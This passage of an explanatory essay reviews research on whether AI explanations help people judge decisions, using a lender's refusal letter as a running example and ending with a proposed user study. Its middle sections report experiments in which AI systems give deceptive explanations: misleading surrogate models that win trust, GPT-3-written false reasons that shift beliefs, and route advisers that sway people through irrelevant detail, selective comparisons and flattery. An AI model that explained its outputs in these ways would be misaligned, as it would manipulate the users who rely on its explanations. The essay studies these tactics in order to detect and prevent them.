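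Satisfaction also depends on the situation. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that consumers generally disliked counterfactual explanations, which are popular among academics, except after a bad result such as a denied loan. A lender that tests its refusal letters on satisfied customers may therefore choose the wrong kind of explanation.

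### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Most research on explainable AI measures none of the four outcomes. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject, but only 253 had a phrase such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128 (0.7% of the total) reported a study with people.

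The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search terms omitted the common phrase "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would leave the figure at 7%. They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested their methods on users. By either measure, most papers that call a method explainable offer no evidence that anyone understood the explanations.

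Many of the 128 studies were weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on only two or three experts. Some asked participants only whether they thought the result was explainable, or had them compare it with an explanation full of grammatical errors. At best, those questions measure satisfaction. A lender's staff also cannot test a letter by reading it themselves, because experts who help design an explanation can greatly overestimate how well they understand it.

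### How a misleading explanation creates trust

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether an explanation could make people trust a model they would reject if they saw it. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use when advising judges on bail. The students most wanted the model to ignore race and gender, and to consider whether the defendant had previously been in jail or missed a court date.

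The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the other two facts. They also built three surrogate models that each agreed with the real one in 97% to 99% of cases. In the main experiment, 41 of the 47 students each saw either the real model or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
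|---|---|---|---|
| the real model | yes | no | 9.1% |
| first surrogate | yes | yes | 10% |
| second surrogate | no | no | 70% |
| third surrogate | no | yes | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between the top two rows and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance. The surrogates could leave out race and gender because other facts about the defendants carried much of the same information. Most students based their answers on whether race and gender appeared in the explanations, even though they had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations.

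In a small follow-up, six other students could explore different explanations of the model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish that this approach works, but the result is a reason to consider letting people ask questions instead of giving them a fixed summary.

### How false reasons persuade people

Language models can also write convincing reasons for false statements. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI system's verdict on whether each statement was true, which was sometimes wrong, and could revise their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw reasons written by GPT-3,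 an early language model.

A wrong verdict without reasons raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. People also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, possibly because many ratings were roughly right to begin with and honest explanations had less to change.

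Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Explanations whose reasons did not logically support the verdict were less persuasive. The researchers had selected the better explanations from GPT-3's output, so typical ones might have persuaded fewer people, but current models write much better than GPT-3.

Headlines are hard to check on the spot, but an applicant knows her own income and debts. If a chatbot tells her that her debts are too high, she should ask for the figure it used, because she can compare that with her own records. She can't easily check a fluent paragraph about "overall financial resilience".

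### How advice on satisfying explanations helps deceivers

Designers who want to write satisfying explanations often turn to research on what people like. According to that research, people prefer explanations that are selective, contrast one option with another, and sound conversational, and they care little about probabilities. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) used these findings to build four deceptive route advisers.

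Fifty participants chose a route on a map that showed each route's travel time. An adviser then recommended a route, usually a longer one, and they chose again. One adviser made many true but irrelevant remarks about topography and traffic signals. Another compared its route only with even slower ones. A third recited formulas for speed and distance, and the fourth flattered participants for their "discerning taste".

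The first two persuaded people to switch more than 43% of the time, compared with 15% for the formulas and 18% for the flattery. Of the 50 participants, 44 changed their route at least once. When the researchers asked participants at the end which adviser they would like in their car, 44 chose one of the four, mostly the two that had misled people most often, so a company that measured only satisfaction would have considered those two successful.

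Masters and colleagues then tried an adviser that still recommended a route against the driver's interest, but gave no reasons and showed all the routes in a table ranked by speed. It changed people's minds only 10.7% of the time. The researchers both removed the reasons and changed the layout, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. The stakes were also low, since participants didn't have to drive the routes.

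They advise designers to include only relevant information, let people make their own comparisons, avoid sounding like a friend, and provide the full data behind a decision on request. These guidelines would suit a refusal letter. A lender that compares an applicant with one flattering example of a successful customer does much the same as the second adviser.

### Why perceived fairness is a poor measure of fairness

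Even accurate explanations can change people's opinion of a system without helping them judge it. In an experiment reported in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher, earning a small bonus for every correct answer. An AI system recommended an answer each time and was right in eight cases and wrong in six. In all six errors, the system followed gender stereotypes, labelling women professors as teachers and men teachers as professors.

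One group saw only the recommendations. Another also saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as pronouns. The highlights came from two real models that used different words but gave the same recommendations for all 14 people, so both sets of explanations were accurate.

Participants who saw job-related words rated the AI's fairness 3.53 out of 5 on average, while those who saw gendered words rated it 2.54, although its recommendations were identical. People who thought the system least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who thought it fairest.

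But suspicion did not help people find the errors. Accuracy was 59% without explanations, 57% with job-related words and 58% with gendered words, and the differences were not statistically significant. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the system than those who saw job-related ones, but the extra overrides were no more accurate.

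The gendered explanations did reduce one measure of unfairness. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers and 22% of the men, a gap of 19 points. Highlighting gendered words cut the gap to about 10 points, because participants made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap. An examiner who looked only at this gap would miss that some men were now worse off and that overall accuracy had not improved.

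A lender could therefore raise its fairness ratings by choosing an explanation method that highlights less suspicious facts, without changing any decisions. The ratings also depend on whom the lender asks. Deck and colleagues quote one study in which people who received a favourable decision tended to consider it fair after almost any style of explanation. In another, perceived fairness fell when explanations helped people understand that a distribution was biased, so a lower rating can mean that an explanation worked.

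### When explanations help people notice unfairness

The clearest positive results here come from an experiment about loans. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) analysed the answers of 350 Americans who predicted whether people would repay small loans on time. An AI system made its own prediction for each applicant, and some participants saw a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to that prediction. Everyone judged ten applicants, received further information about bias, and then judged ten more.

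The researchers had deliberately biased the system. In each set of ten, it predicted that three of the five men would repay on time but only two of the five women. Some participants saw profiles that included the applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, and in that version the system marked down people from women's colleges. This second version resembles the lender's rule against part-time workers, which disadvantages women without using their sex.

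The information shown between the two sets always included a general warning about bias and the system's lower acceptance rate for women. In the university version, some participants also saw how strongly each college was associated with women.

| What participants received | When the system used gender | When it used university |
|---|---|---|
| explanations only | they noticed the unfairness more, but accepted fewer women | they didn't notice the unfairness more, and accepted fewer women |
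| information about bias, no explanations | no significant change | those who also learned about the colleges noticed more, but their decisions were no fairer |
| both | they accepted more women than before the information, but the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates did not rise significantly | they noticed the unfairness more, and their decisions became fairer |

People noticed unfairness and then made less fair decisions. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped participants rationalise the system's predictions. In the invented data, women were also less likely to repay, so people who followed the biased system became more accurate as well as less fair.

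Participants always received the information about bias before the second set, so practice could explain some of the improvement. It probably doesn't explain much, since people who received the acceptance rates without explanations barely changed.

The results suggest that when a lender refuses a woman a loan because she works part-time, it could easily improve its letter by adding its acceptance rates for men and women and the share of each group that works part-time. Together with the explanation that her hours counted against her, these figures would give her enough information to suspect indirect discrimination. But the participants were deciding about other people's loans, so the experiment did not test whether a refused applicant could use such information to contest a decision.

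Other formats may also help. Danry and colleagues describe earlier research in which an AI system turned its explanations into questions. People recognised logically flawed statements better with these questions than with explanations from a system that was always right. A letter could also use a question, such as "Our records show that you have been in your job for two years. Is that correct?" In another study, making people think for themselves before they saw the AI's advice reduced their over-reliance on it, though they found this more tiring.

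The benefits of explanations depend heavily on the task. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a study in which explanations greatly improved people's ability to detect deception, but also a review that found no significant gain in accuracy in most experiments. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which found that AI systems may lead to worse decisions when they explain their recommendations than when they give recommendations alone.

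### Loan officers who prefer not to know

Most of these experiments showed people the explanation, but a loan officer may be free to ignore it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied whether people would choose to look at explanations. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender issuing real $10,000 loans, and could use an AI system's predictions of who would repay.

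*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarizes an earlier version of the paper. According to this summary, participants chose between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom the system rated a higher risk. About 80% chose to see the system's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see explanations when they had the option.

Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, another summary, reports that some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others earned a dollar only if the loan was repaid. The second group was more likely to look at the predictions but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations. This difference almost disappeared when the explanation contained arbitrary details instead of race and gender. People with money at stake seem to have avoided learning that the profitable choice might be discriminatory, which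 Chan describes as willful ignorance.

Participants who learned that the system penalised non-white or female borrowers were more likely to override its recommendation. Altiorem reports a 7.4-point shift towards dividing the money equally. Other participants could impose penalties, and they imposed heavier ones on people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered.

The bonus explains only part of the avoidance. More than half of participants skipped the explanations overall, so many must have had other reasons, such as haste or indifference. The participants came from Prolific, an online research panel, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*. Professional loan officers have more experience but may also have larger bonuses.

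A second experiment found that people undervalue explanations even when fairness isn't involved. The AI system rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they could now discount the rating if the gap was the reason for it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% when the researchers explained this reasoning to them.

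The same could happen to an officer who knows that the refused woman had just paid a deposit on a flat. He needs the explanation to find out whether her low balance was what counted against her, but he may think he already knows enough. A lender should therefore show the reasons on the same screen as the score and record whether officers open further details. If it tests explanations only on staff who have to read them, it will overestimate how much the explanations help.

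### A test for the refused applicant

A lender, regulator or consumer group could find out fairly cheaply whether a refusal letter helps people act by comparing the lender's usual letter with a plain list of every fact the lender used and the value it recorded for each.

1. **Recruit people similar to the lender's applicants**, including some who have little experience of banks or find official letters hard to read.
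2. **Give each person a folder about an invented applicant**, with payslips, a bank statement and an employment contract. Ask them to imagine that they are this person and that the lender has refused them.
3. **Plant one error that caused the refusal.** In half the folders, it should concern a fact the usual letter mentions, such as a balance of 14,000 dollars that the lender recorded as 4,000. In the other half, it should concern a fact the letter leaves out, such as income. A few extra folders should contain no error, to show how often people report one that isn't there.
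4. **Assign the letter or the list at random**, and ask, "What would you do now?" Don't mention errors yet, because a real letter wouldn't.
5. **Ask participants to look for mistakes**, and then to predict whether the lender would accept them if a particular fact changed.
6. **Ask about satisfaction and trust last**, so that these questions don't influence what people do.

Two markers who don't know which document each person received should judge the answers against a list of workable next steps. Asking the lender to correct the balance would count, but saving another 10,000 dollars would not if the applicant already has the money.

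A test with about 95 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 30% to 50% in the share who find the error. Detecting an increase from 40% to 50% would take about 390 per group. Reaching separate conclusions about the two kinds of error requires twice as many people.

The list will do better on that half of the folders, because nobody can find a mistake in a fact that the letter omits. But people may not spot one wrong number among 20, or know what to do about it. The letter may do better at the second task, because it points to the facts that mattered. If each document has a different strength, the lender should try a third version that combines them, and check that the extra length doesn't put people off.

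Suppose 70 of 100 people call the letter helpful but only 25 find the error, while 45 of 100 call the list helpful and 55 find the error. The list's advantage in finding errors is 30 points, give or take about 13. A lender that reported only helpfulness ratings would choose the letter, so someone other than the lender should choose the main outcome before seeing the results.

The tester should also ask people whether the document they read shows that the lender treats men and women equally. Neither document shows this. If many people answer yes after reading the letter, it has misled them even though everything in it is true. The tester could then add the acceptance rates for men and women and see whether fewer people make this mistake.

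Pretending to be an applicant is different from being refused a loan, so the lender should follow the experiment with a trial on real refusals. It could randomly send each refused applicant one of two lawful versions of its letter and count how many people request corrections, get the refusal overturned or later obtain a loan. Complaints alone would be a poor measure, because fewer complaints could mean that people are satisfied or that they have stopped noticing mistakes. To tell which, an outsider could check a random sample of refused applicants' files for errors, have the lender correct any it finds, and count how many of the affected applicants had already complained.
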